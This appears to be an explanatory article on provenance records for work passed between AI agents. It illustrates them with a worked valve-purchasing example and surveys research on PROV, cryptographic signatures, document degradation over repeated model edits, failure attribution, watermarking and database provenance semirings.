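# Provenance chains for AI agent outputs: judging inherited work by its history of edits

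## What a receiving agent inherits and what a record of its history contains

A provenance chain is a linked record of the sources, systems and changes that led to a piece of work. Museums keep such records for paintings, and engineers keep them for scientific data and software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, calls tools such as a web browser, and acts on the results. Provenance records now matter for agents too, because agents increasingly continue work that other agents, tools or people have begun. An agent that takes over a table of figures or a half-written program has to decide how much to rely on it.

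Agents inherit work because many jobs outgrow a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at a time, and because developers divide large jobs among several agents. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) calls all the resulting transfers handoffs. A handoff happens within a single run when software compresses the agent's earlier context into a summary, between runs when the agent stores a memory and retrieves it later, and between agents when one reports to another or takes over its unfinished work.

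Inherited state is work or information that an agent receives from earlier systems and did not produce itself. The receiving agent must decide whether and how to use it. An agent that resumes from a summary of its own earlier run is in nearly the same position, because its context contains nothing else from that run.

### Files, memories and messages

The state an agent inherits is often a file, such as source code, a spreadsheet or a draft report. The agent can open the file and, if it is code, run it. Files in a version-control system come with a history of edits, while a file in a shared folder may come with little more than a name and a date. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested how well models pick up unfinished work, much of it in code repositories, on 1,039 tasks. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2, took over the same prior work at the same points.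 Handing over the state in a structured form helped all six find the relevant files and passages of code, and helped most of them continue the job.

A stored memory is usually much smaller, perhaps one sentence such as "the purchasing manager prefers suppliers who deliver within a week". The agent may retrieve it months later without the conversation it came from. Its presence in the store is weak evidence that it is true. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) points out that admitting a statement into memory records only that the system received it. Frequent retrieval adds no further evidence, because it reflects how the software indexes its memories and involves no independent confirmation.

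An agent also inherits messages from other agents, such as summaries, plans and answers to questions. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a message is meant to let the next agent continue without going back through everything that came before. But the receiving agent cannot see what the sender left out or reworded. A condition that someone had to meet before acting can arrive as only a caveat.

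Files, memories and messages may also describe things that have already happened in the world, and then their history matters even if the content is accurate. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an invoice, INV-42, that the user has confirmed and an earlier model has paid. Nobody has yet delivered the receipt or verified its delivery. A successor that starts again from the user's original request will pay the invoice twice. To continue properly, it needs to know which steps are complete and which remain open.

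### A price that changes on the way

Suppose a small manufacturer uses four agents to buy valves. Agent A collects supplier prices from web pages. Agent B builds a table from them. Agent C summarises the table in a paragraph, and agent D reads the paragraph and must order 1,000 valves. One supplier, Kestrel, lists a unit price of 4.80 on its page, and B's table has the same price, but C's summary has 8.40.

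D relies on the summary and buys from the next cheapest supplier at 5.20 each, spending 5,200. If 4.80 was right, the manufacturer has overpaid by 400. No software reports an error, and the valves arrive on time.

Without a record, D has only a paragraph that gives Kestrel's price as 8.40, which is plausible for a valve. D can either accept the price or repeat A's work by visiting every supplier's page again.

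A list of names helps only slightly. D now knows that A, B and C all worked on the paragraph. If C has gotten figures wrong before, D might trust the summary less, but it would have to distrust the correct prices along with the wrong one. The list doesn't show that a price changed, let alone which price or at which step.

With a full record of changes, D can trace the Kestrel price from the summary back to the table, and from the table back to the web page. The price is 4.80 in the summary and the table but 8.40 on the web page, and the record shows that C had only B's table to work from. D can therefore narrow its search for the fault from a dozen prices and three agents to one price in the step between the web page and the table.

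### The parts of a record

The usual vocabulary for such records comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which defines three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a car, a file or an idea. An activity takes place over time and involves entities, for instance by using, changing or generating them. An agent is something that bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for another agent's actions.

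PROV uses "agent" more broadly than "AI agent", to cover people and organisations as well as running software. PROV can also represent delegation, in which one agent acts for another that keeps some of the responsibility. A record of the valve order can therefore name both agent C and the manufacturer C works for.

In the plainer terms of the valve order, an entity is an item, an activity is a step, and the PROV agent is the responsible system. A derivation link is a recorded statement that one item came from another. With times and differences added, the full record that D consults might look like this:

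| Item (entity) | Step (activity) | Responsible system (agent) | Derivation link | Time | Difference in Kestrel's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved web page | Fetching | A | From Kestrel's website | 10:02 | None (4.80) |
| Price table | Tabulating | B | From the saved web page | 10:09 | None (4.80) |
| Summary | Summarising | C | From the price table | 10:15 | 4.80 became 8.40 |

The last column takes the most work to fill. An entity in PROV has fixed aspects, so each revision of a document is a new entity, linked to the old one as its revision. W3C defines no special attributes for a revision, so the link alone does not show what changed. Someone has to store the difference or keep both versions for comparison. A program can compare two versions of a table mechanically, but comparing a table with a paragraph of prose is harder because the program must first match each figure in the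 paragraph to a cell.

An activity may use one entity and generate another that does not derive from the first. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Use is therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and PROV does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place. If C had opened both B's table and an old price list, a record of use would list both, and someone would still have to judge which of them the 8.40 came from.

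Whoever writes the record makes that judgement. W3C therefore lets a set of provenance statements count as an entity with its own author and date, so that a reader can check where the record itself came from. D has good reason to check this if C wrote the entry about C's own step.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) works through a case similar to the valve order. A blogger, Betty, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She uses the record to trace the chart to Derek, the analyst who compiled it, then to the steps he took and the government dataset he used. She finds nothing wrong with the compilation, so she opens the dataset and sees that data for one postal area are missing. The agency issues a revised dataset and Derek makes a new chart. The agency can work out from the times in the record that the faulty chart stood for about a month and the correction took about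 30 hours.

Betty used the record to decide where to look, but she found the fault by inspecting the data. The record was also incomplete, which PROV permits. The newspaper left out its editorial process, and the chart company did not name its software. D therefore cannot assume that a step missing from the record never happened. For AI agents, the gaps would include the prompts and model calls behind each step. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds its own types for recording these.

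### Hashes, signatures and logs

Anyone who can edit a table can in principle edit its record too. Protection against this starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a hash algorithm secure when nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to the file will, with very high probability, produce a different digest. If B publishes the digest of its table and someone later changes 4.80 to 8.40 in the file, D can recompute the digest and see that it differs from the published one. This tells D that the file changed, but not where. A bare digest stored next to the file protects very little, because whoever replaces the file can also replace the digest.

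A digital signature ties the digest to a particular party. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a private key and a public key. B typically computes the digest of its table and uses the private key to produce a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the table and B's key. Only someone with the private key can produce such a signature, so B must keep that key secret to prevent others from signing as B.

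A log is simpler than either. NIST defines it as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's systems and networks. For the valve order, it might have one line for C reading the table at 10:14 and another for C writing the summary at 10:15. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes such traces from provenance. Traces let a reader inspect individual events and items, and provenance adds the relations among them, such as which item derives from which. An administrator can quietly delete a line from an ordinary log. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry carries the digest of the previous entry.

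### Four questions about one price

When D receives the summary, it has four questions to ask: who wrote it, whether anyone has altered it since, what it came from, and whether it is correct. D can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another, particularly when the answer is backed by cryptography.

Suppose every agent signs its output. D checks C's signature on the summary and B's signature on the table. Both are valid, which shows only that neither item has changed since it was signed. The two prices still disagree because the change happened during C's step, before C signed the summary.

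A signature identifies the key used to sign a document, but it doesn't prove who wrote the content. *Witnessd* (2026) describes Alice, who signs a document with her private key. Her signature proves that she has the key and endorses the content, but she could have had a language model generate the text, then made up a series of earlier drafts and signed the hash of each one. Similarly, a valid signature on the valve order shows that C's key was used, and D has to trust that only C could use it.

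The third question is about derivation, and a derivation link answers it as well as whoever wrote the link was able and willing to. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it, which matters for D. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. A link from the summary to the table shows where C got its material, but not whether the table supports the figure of 8.40. In this case, the table contradicts it.

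Correctness is a separate matter again. *Stored Is Not Supported* sets this out in a short list of inferences that a memory system should not make. For a claim v, in slightly simplified notation:

- Admitted(v) ⇏ True(v)
- Authenticated(v) ⇏ True(v)
- Supported(v) ⇏ True(v)
- not Supported(v) ⇏ not True(v)

"Admitted" means the claim is in the store, "authenticated" means cryptography confirms its recorded origin, and "supported" means it meets the system's rules for evidence and derivation. None of these makes a claim true. The last line is there because a price with no recorded history may still be correct, so D should treat it as unverified rather than false.

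A machine can check correctness in a limited sense. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) argues that proof of origin and after-the-fact logs may not be enough for systems that act on their own, and proposes that selected actions carry a compact certificate showing that they satisfy a formal specification. For the valve order, the specification could require that the total equal the quantity times the unit price, or that the supplier be on an approved list. An order at 5.20 from the second supplier would pass both tests. The certificate would cover whether Kestrel really charges 8.40 only if the specification tied the price to a trusted source.

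So D has to infer the answer to the fourth question from the answers to the other three. In the record above, C read only a table that contained 4.80, there is no source for 8.40, and the two figures have the same digits in a different order. The most likely explanation is a copying error, and D should send the summary back or check Kestrel's page. If the record also showed that C fetched Kestrel's page at 10:14 and saved a copy that lists 8.40, the same difference would look like a correction, and 4.80 would probably be the outdated price. In either case, the record goes back no further than Kestrel's website, and if Kestrel has not updated the page since its last price rise, both figures could be wrong.

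## How work degrades as models edit it, and how hard the damage is to trace

On average, more edits do more harm, because each one can introduce an error, and strong models do less harm per edit than weak ones. These averages are much less useful for judging a single document, because most of the damage comes from a few bad edits. A receiving agent that knows only how many models have edited a document, and which ones, can therefore make only a rough estimate of its quality.

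### Twenty edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long sequences of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments that models read and write), five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the tasks do not require.

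Scoring an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and writing correct answers for 52 fields would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by making every task reversible. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, the model merges the files back into one ledger, ordered by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. Each run chains ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and every interaction starts from the previous one's output.

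The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub>)

where s is the original document, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub> is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the results give as a percentage. A separate program for each field reads the document into a structured form before comparing. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g costs nothing.

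Every model lost content. After 20 interactions, the 19 models had lost about half of the document on average, and the best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, had lost about a quarter.

### Why a count of edits or a short test is not enough

If every round trip did the same proportional damage, the score after ten round trips (RS@20) would equal the score after one (RS@2) raised to the tenth power. The last column of this table gives that prediction for three models.

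| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Prediction from constant decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |

All three models did better than predicted, because the loss per round trip shrank as the runs went on. GPT 5 beat its prediction by 7 points and Kimi K2.5 beat its by 25, so GPT 5 finished 16 points behind Kimi K2.5, although the prediction had put it slightly ahead. Gemini 3 Flash also overtook Mistral Large 3, going from 6.4 points behind after two interactions to 0.3 points ahead after 20.

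The number of edits is an even worse guide to how much the work has degraded if the record doesn't name the model. After the same 20 interactions, scores ranged from 10.0 for GPT 5 Nano to 80.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Knowing the model's name helps, but the damage is uneven across documents. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. Critical failures account for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. At least one occurred in 38.1% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 55.2% for GPT 5.4. So about six in ten of Gemini's documents went through 20 interactions without a single large loss, while the others lost a lot in one or two steps. An agent that receives a document with the record "Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 edits" cannot tell whether it had such a loss.

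Formulas that assign a fixed loss to every handoff call for caution. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates that two tiers of delegation keep 53.6% of what a single agent keeps, three tiers 28.7% and four tiers 15.4%. These figures come from multiplication, on the assumption that each briefing between agents goes wrong independently and with the same probability. The paper measures something different from DELEGATE-52, but Kimi K2.5's result shows how far off such a multiplication can be after only ten steps.

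Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 interactions by repeating the same tasks, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60%. The damage slowed but didn't level off, because the models kept making new mistakes on tasks they had already done.

### What the document and the task contribute

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it essentially without loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions, and Python is the only field in which most models qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, qualifies in 11 of the 52 fields. In more than 80% of model-field combinations, the document lost at least a fifth of its content.

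Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured text, such as chess records, than on text with a rich vocabulary that seldom repeats. Splitting a document, merging it or classifying its parts caused more damage than local changes to the wording. Longer documents also suffered more damage. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the irrelevant documents from its context raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%. A record of who edited a file would include these factors only if it also described the file and the work.

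The type of damage also depended on the model's strength, with weak models mostly deleting content and the strongest mostly altering it. In the valve order from the previous section, agent D could catch a missing supplier by counting the rows, but that would not reveal a change in Kestrel's price from 4.80 to 8.40.

In the main experiment, the models had to write out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a simple harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, with functions for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with tools, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Tools ought to make editing safer because a model can change only the lines that need changing, but these models still wrote files out by hand more often than they edited them with code. They also took in two to five times as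 much text as they did without tools.

The harness may partly explain that result. *DocOps* (2026), a later document-work benchmark, found that success depended on the combination of model and harness. Several open models improved substantially when moved from plain document tools to a harness called Terminus-2, but even the best combination was far from fully reliable. In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026), the DELEGATE-52 team at Microsoft Research calls its benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but does not say by how much.

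DELEGATE-52 has other limits. One model performs every edit in a run, and nobody reviews the document in between. The tasks have to be reversible, which rules out ordinary requests such as improving the style of a report. A high score also doesn't prove that the model did the edit well, because a partial edit is easier to undo. A model acting as judge found that 16.7% of sampled steps were only partial attempts, so the scores may be slightly too high.

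The tested models are also no longer the newest. GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so current models may well do better. No one appears to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with current models to confirm this.

### The same editors with different inputs

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a different kind of task. In each of 56 small interactive programs, an agent has to work out hidden rules over several attempts, called lives. A 300-character note can state the rules of any of these programs, and an agent that starts with such a note almost always succeeds.

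The experiment compares one agent that plays eight lives and remembers everything with a chain of eight agents that play one life each. Each agent in the chain receives a 300-character note from the one before it and writes a new one for the next. With both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life.

Two further chains show where the rest went. Let M be the average score of the single agent with its full memory, and R the score of the ordinary chain. F is the score of a chain in which every new agent receives the complete record of all earlier lives. C is the score of a chain in which every agent plays from a 300-character note, but whoever writes the note can consult the complete record. The loss then splits into three parts:

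M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

On the ten programs where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, with scores out of 5, this comes to

4.24 − 1.65 = (−0.05) + 0.82 + 1.82

Replacing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing the record into a short note lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82.

The three chains scored 1.65, 3.47 and 4.29, although each consisted of eight agents running the same model. A list of editors would be identical for all three, so it could not have predicted the difference. The chains differed in what each agent could see when it played and when it wrote. A derivation link records this by showing whether a note came from the full record or only from the last note. The programs are small and artificial, so the size of the loss may be quite different in real work.

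*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found a much smaller loss when models only had to repeat what they received. Each chain passed a briefing with twelve facts through six steps, and each model had to restate all of it in a given format. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61.2% to 81.7%. Zeng concludes that severe loss over several steps requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content, as the tasks in DELEGATE-52 do.

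With the small model, a short test would again have given a misleading ranking, although the same format led after one step and after six. JSON, a format with fixed named fields, ranked fourth of five after one step because the small model lost 20% of the facts when converting the briefing. It then lost less than 5 points over the remaining steps and finished second. Free prose started ahead of JSON but lost almost 22 points over those same steps.

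Zeng also planted an error. After the third step, a program replaced one person's name in the small model's message with a plausible wrong name. The wrong name survived three more steps in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and did no detectable harm to the other eleven facts. Nothing in the message contradicted the name, so a later model could not have corrected it without going back to the source. GPT-6.1 Sol did somewhat better with the hidden rules, where new evidence arrived in each life. It corrected a false statement in the next note 16% of the time and repeated it 60% of the time. If no editor could check a statement, its survival is poor evidence that it is true.

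All of these chains used one model from start to finish. No study seems to have mixed strong and weak models in one chain, so it is hard to say whether D should judge a document by its best editor, its worst or its last. Zeng's wrong name suggests that a strong last editor would not repair an error that looks plausible.

### Checks between the steps

A model that checks its own work before passing it on can introduce as many errors as it corrects. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), the model Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers to 1,319 school maths problems. It corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, lowering its total from 1,220 correct to 1,216. The model often hit a limit on the length of its reasoning, and it might do better without one. In *What to Format and How* (2026), models that re-evaluated their own document formatting did no better or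 slightly worse, because they found faults in correct content and changed it. Any gains came from rerunning tool calls that had failed.

A second model reviewing the work can miss damage even when it sees both versions of the document. In a test in DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched the originals, and compared its ratings with the scores from their specialised programs. The rank correlation was 0.63. It fell to 0.47 when they left out the easy cases, in which the two versions differed greatly in length, so the ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation. Models acting as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly, because a document with one wrong quantity looks almost the same as the original. A reviewer that reads both price lists for the valve order could miss the Kestrel price in the same way.

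A check against a written rule is more dependable if the rule covers the error. In a purchasing workflow from *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a model's plan left out a required reference to the preferred vendor in all three runs. Software that compared the plan with a fixed list of requirements rejected it each time until the model added the reference. Without the check, the omission remained in all three runs. Three runs are very few, and the check improved the recorded justification but not the outcome, since both versions of the workflow reached the right business result.

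Strict checks also reject good work. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) describes a system that writes documentation for code and verifies each document before reusing it as a reference. Its developers inspected 29 documents that never passed and judged all of them correct. In 18 cases the wording conflicted with the documentation of a neighbouring component, and in the other 11 the score fell just short of the threshold. The developers accept these rejections in order to keep errors from spreading. For a receiving agent, "failed verification" in a record is therefore not proof of an error.

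### Finding the step responsible

If an error gets past the checks, someone may want to trace it to its source, which researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as predicting the earliest step e whose error ultimately caused the failure, given the log h₁, h₂, …, hₙ of a run that ended in a wrong answer. Step accuracy is the share of logs for which the prediction is exactly e. Agent accuracy is the share for which the predicted step belongs to the right agent.

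Identifying the agent that made an error is easier than identifying the exact step, because one agent may take many steps. If four agents take 15 steps each, a random guess names the right agent a quarter of the time and the right step one time in 60. But knowing the step is more useful to D, which would otherwise have to distrust all of C's prices.

Later work builds on the Who&When benchmark. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as 184 logs of failed runs on general tasks such as web research, 126 from automatically designed teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built one. Human experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, going through several rounds to reach agreement. The benchmark's baseline methods prompt a language model to read the whole log and name the step, to judge the steps one at a time, or to keep halving the log until one step is left. *Neglected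 Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the agents in what is evidently the same set of logs ran on GPT-4o, so the failures come from a model that lost 85% of the content in DELEGATE-52.

Later benchmarks define a correct label in different ways. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) uses, contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. It was built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but the errors are artificial, and methods that find them may do worse on mistakes models make on their own.

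*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the opposite approach with MP-Bench, a benchmark that collects expert labels from several perspectives instead of a single answer. It argues that automatic labelling is unreliable for logs this complex, and that even experts can find the cause of a failure ambiguous. The valve order shows why collecting several perspectives is reasonable. C wrote the wrong price, so C's step is the earliest error. But D placed an order for 5,200 without checking a price that was nearly double the one in the table, and a buyer reviewing the process might consider that the more important failure.

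*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) relaxes the scoring by also counting a prediction as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the labelled step. This is sensible if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, but less useful to software that has to undo one specific edit.

These benchmarks all start from a run that somebody already knows went wrong, but errors in inherited work often go unnoticed. Nobody noticed the error in the valve order, so nobody had a reason to open the log. Wang and colleagues also found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain from source to final action.

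Some losses are not caused by any single step. In the chains of eight agents with hidden rules, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes had about half of the facts right and 6% wrong, and left out the rest. Many of the missing rules could be found only by comparing several lives, and each agent had seen just one. Most of the damage came from the decision to pass on notes without the record behind them. Someone searching for the earliest error would find no false statement behind a missing rule, and might blame a step that did not cause the loss.

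Tracing even a definite error to a single step requires correct intermediate versions to compare against. DELEGATE-52 scores a document only after a full round trip, such as splitting a ledger and merging it again. It has no correct version of the split ledger, so when the merged ledger is wrong, the score can't show whether the model made the mistake while splitting or while merging.

### Identifying the editors from the text alone

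All of these methods need a log, but text often gets separated from its log, as when someone copies a paragraph from an agent's report into an email. Two research groups have tried to put the record into the text itself with a form of watermarking. A language model chooses each token from a range of likely candidates, so software can make it slightly favor certain tokens. A reader doesn't notice the pattern, but a program that knows it can detect it in a long enough passage.

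Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give every agent its own secret key, which determines the direction of the tilt. To find out who wrote what, an auditor who holds all the keys moves a window of w tokens along the text and computes for each agent a at each position t

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ x<sub>j</sub>(a)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the window and x<sub>j</sub>(a) measures how well token j fits the pattern of agent a. The agent with the highest score is the likely author. A second procedure looks for points where the lead changes, and these become the boundaries between authors. Nian and colleagues report accurate results even after they removed the agents' names and scrambled the boundaries between messages.

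The method works only if the auditor is trustworthy and every agent applies its key honestly while generating text, which requires control over how the model picks tokens. Edits by people or by agents outside the scheme carry no signal. Because the method picks the best match among registered agents, it could attribute those edits to an agent that didn't make them. It also recovers the order in which passages appear in the text, which may not be the order in which the agents wrote them, and it gives no information about overwritten drafts.

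Chang and Echizen (2025), in *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance*, address the problem of overwritten drafts. Their system records the whole sequence of agents so far by tilting each text towards certain tokens. Each possible sequence has its own list of favoured tokens, covering for instance half the vocabulary. Before an agent writes, the software decodes the sequence from the text the agent received and adds the agent to the end. It then tilts the new text towards the list for the longer sequence. The full order of agents can therefore be decoded from the last text alone, even if none of the earlier agents' words remain.

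The software decodes it by counting the favoured tokens for every possible sequence and picking the sequence with the most. With n agents and T steps there are (n + 1)<sup>T</sup> sequences, since a place can also be empty. That is 15,625 for four agents and six steps, the largest case Chang and Echizen tested, but about 7 × 10²⁰ for ten agents and 20 steps. Their agents all ran the same one-billion-parameter model and only continued a passage of prose. If the software has to infer the current step from the text, one decoding mistake may also ruin all the later sequences.

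Neither method would help D much with the Kestrel price. Both rely on a choice between tokens that would serve equally well, and no other number can stand in for the correct price. An agent that changes one cell of a table with a line of code also generates hardly any text to carry a signal. At best, D would learn that C wrote the paragraph, but not that the table C worked from gave the price as 4.80.

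## Recording which step produced what: from database lineage to agent workflows

A watermark doesn't record which inputs a step used, so software has to record derivation as the work happens. This is easiest when the step follows known rules, as a database query does. Those rules let database researchers define derivation exactly, and their definitions show what is lost when a language model replaces the query.

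### Where a value came from and why a row exists

In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguish two kinds of provenance for a query result. Where-provenance is the location in the source data from which the query extracted a value. Why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on the result's existence.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, illustrate where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel database. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour, and the result includes BayTours. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell in the agency table. The why-provenance of its row includes its entry in the agency table, t₁, and a boat tour in the other table. BayTours offers two boat tours, t₅ and t₆, so either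 {t₁, t₅} or {t₁, t₆} is enough to put it in the result. Cheney and colleagues call each such set a witness.

Lineage, an older kind of record, puts all the contributing rows into one set, here {t₁, t₅, t₆}. If BayTours cancels tour t₅, someone who has only the lineage cannot tell whether the agency still belongs in the result. Someone who has the witnesses can tell that it does, because {t₁, t₆} is still complete.

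Where-provenance would have helped agent D, which had to order valves using a summary that gave Kestrel's price as 8.40 when the underlying table had 4.80. A copied value must equal the value at its source, so if 8.40 appears nowhere in the table, it has no where-provenance there, and a simple program could have flagged it. The same program would miss a price copied from the wrong row, because that price does appear in the table.

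A database can track derivation eagerly or lazily. An eager system carries annotations through the query as it runs, which takes more time and storage. A lazy system stores nothing extra and works out the derivation when somebody asks, by examining the source data, the result and the query, so it fails if the source data are gone by then.

### Derivations as polynomials

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) write the derivation of each query result as a polynomial, with a variable for every source row. Multiplication means that the query used the rows together, and addition means that there was more than one way to derive the result. The BayTours row becomes t₁t₅ + t₁t₆ because the query can derive it from t₁ and t₅ or from t₁ and t₆. The polynomial 2r² + rs describes three derivations, two that use row r twice and one that uses r and s once each.

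Suppose a query lists the suppliers that can deliver within a week. Kestrel qualifies if a stock list (a) shows enough valves and a courier's timetable (b) has a free slot. It also qualifies if an old trade directory (c) marks it as a fast supplier. Its polynomial is

ab + c

D can turn this into a confidence score by giving each source a number between 0 and 1, multiplying along a derivation and taking the maximum across derivations. With 0.9 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the score is

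max(0.9 × 0.8, 0.5) = max(0.72, 0.5) = 0.72

If the stock list turns out to be out of date, D sets a to 0. The first derivation then contributes nothing, and the score falls to 0.5, the score from the directory alone.

Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, shows that the same polynomial can answer quite different questions, depending on the values and operations that the user puts in:

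| Question | Values of a, b, c | Addition | Multiplication | ab + c | With a withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the result follow from trusted sources? | yes, yes, no | or | and | yes | no |
| How confident is it? | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | maximum | product | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| How many derivations does it have? | 1, 1, 1 | sum | product | 2 | 1 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | public, secret, confidential | lower | higher | confidential | confidential |

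All four rows are commutative semirings. A commutative semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the rules of school algebra. The order of terms doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. It need not have subtraction or division. Green and colleagues proved that these are the structures in which the usual rules for rearranging a query still hold.

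They also proved that a system can run the query once, store the polynomials and insert the values later, with the same result as carrying those values through the query from the start. D can therefore revise its judgment of a source without rerunning the query. ORCHESTRA, a system that shares data among several databases, uses this to filter out updates from untrusted sources. Tannen puts the overhead of ORCHESTRA's records at about 30%.

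The confidence score is the maximum over the derivations, so the second, weaker derivation does not raise it. The score is therefore not the probability that Kestrel can deliver. If the three sources were independent and their scores were probabilities, the chance that at least one derivation holds would be 1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.5) = 0.86.

The score can also depend on how someone phrased the query. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows. For one row, the shorter query gives the polynomial t, while the longer one, which looks up the same table twice, gives t² + tt′. With a confidence of 0.8 for t and 0.5 for t′, the row scores 0.8 under the shorter query and max(0.64, 0.4) = 0.64 under the longer one. A yes-or-no judgement of trust is the same for both.

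### What breaks when a model takes the step

Now suppose an agent reads a, b and c and writes that Kestrel can deliver within a week. Everything in a model's context can affect every word it writes, and no published rule separates the sources it needed from the ones it merely read. We can therefore safely record only that the model had all three, which in the algebra is the product abc. The score drops from 0.72 to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and withdrawing the stock list lowers it to 0 instead of 0.5.

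Tannen says that tracking joint use alone is "basically like keeping a log", and that decisions about trust also require tracking the alternatives. Multiplying confidences also penalises agents for reading widely. An agent that consults 20 sources, each with a confidence of 0.95, produces an output with a confidence of 0.36, even if any one of the sources would have been enough.

A model can also add something found in none of its sources, such as a fact from its training or a figure with two digits swapped. Tannen's framework gives untracked data the neutral value 1, which means certainty when the values are confidence scores. A designer could give the model's step its own variable, m, and write the result as m(ab + c). But m would need a value, and in the DELEGATE-52 experiments the same model left some documents nearly intact and badly damaged others.

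Withdrawing a source is also harder with a model than with a query. Setting a to 0 gives exactly what the query would have returned without a, but with a model somebody has to rerun the step without the stock list and compare the two answers. Those answers may differ even if the stock list had no effect, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The lazy approach is also harder to apply to a model, since it depends on reasoning backwards through known rules. Agent developers therefore have to record provenance eagerly or rely on guesses later.

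Omissions are hard to trace even in databases. In 2017, Tannen said it was still unclear how to track negative information, such as why a row is missing from a result. A language model's summary leaves out most of what the model read, so D would often like to know why something is missing from it.

### PROV-AGENT, from prompt to decision

Nobody can trace an output through a model's internal workings the way they can trace a result through a database query, but ordinary software can record the model's inputs and outputs. PROV-AGENT does this for scientific workflows that combine AI agents with conventional programs. It keeps the entities, activities and agents of W3C's PROV standard and adds more specific types under them.

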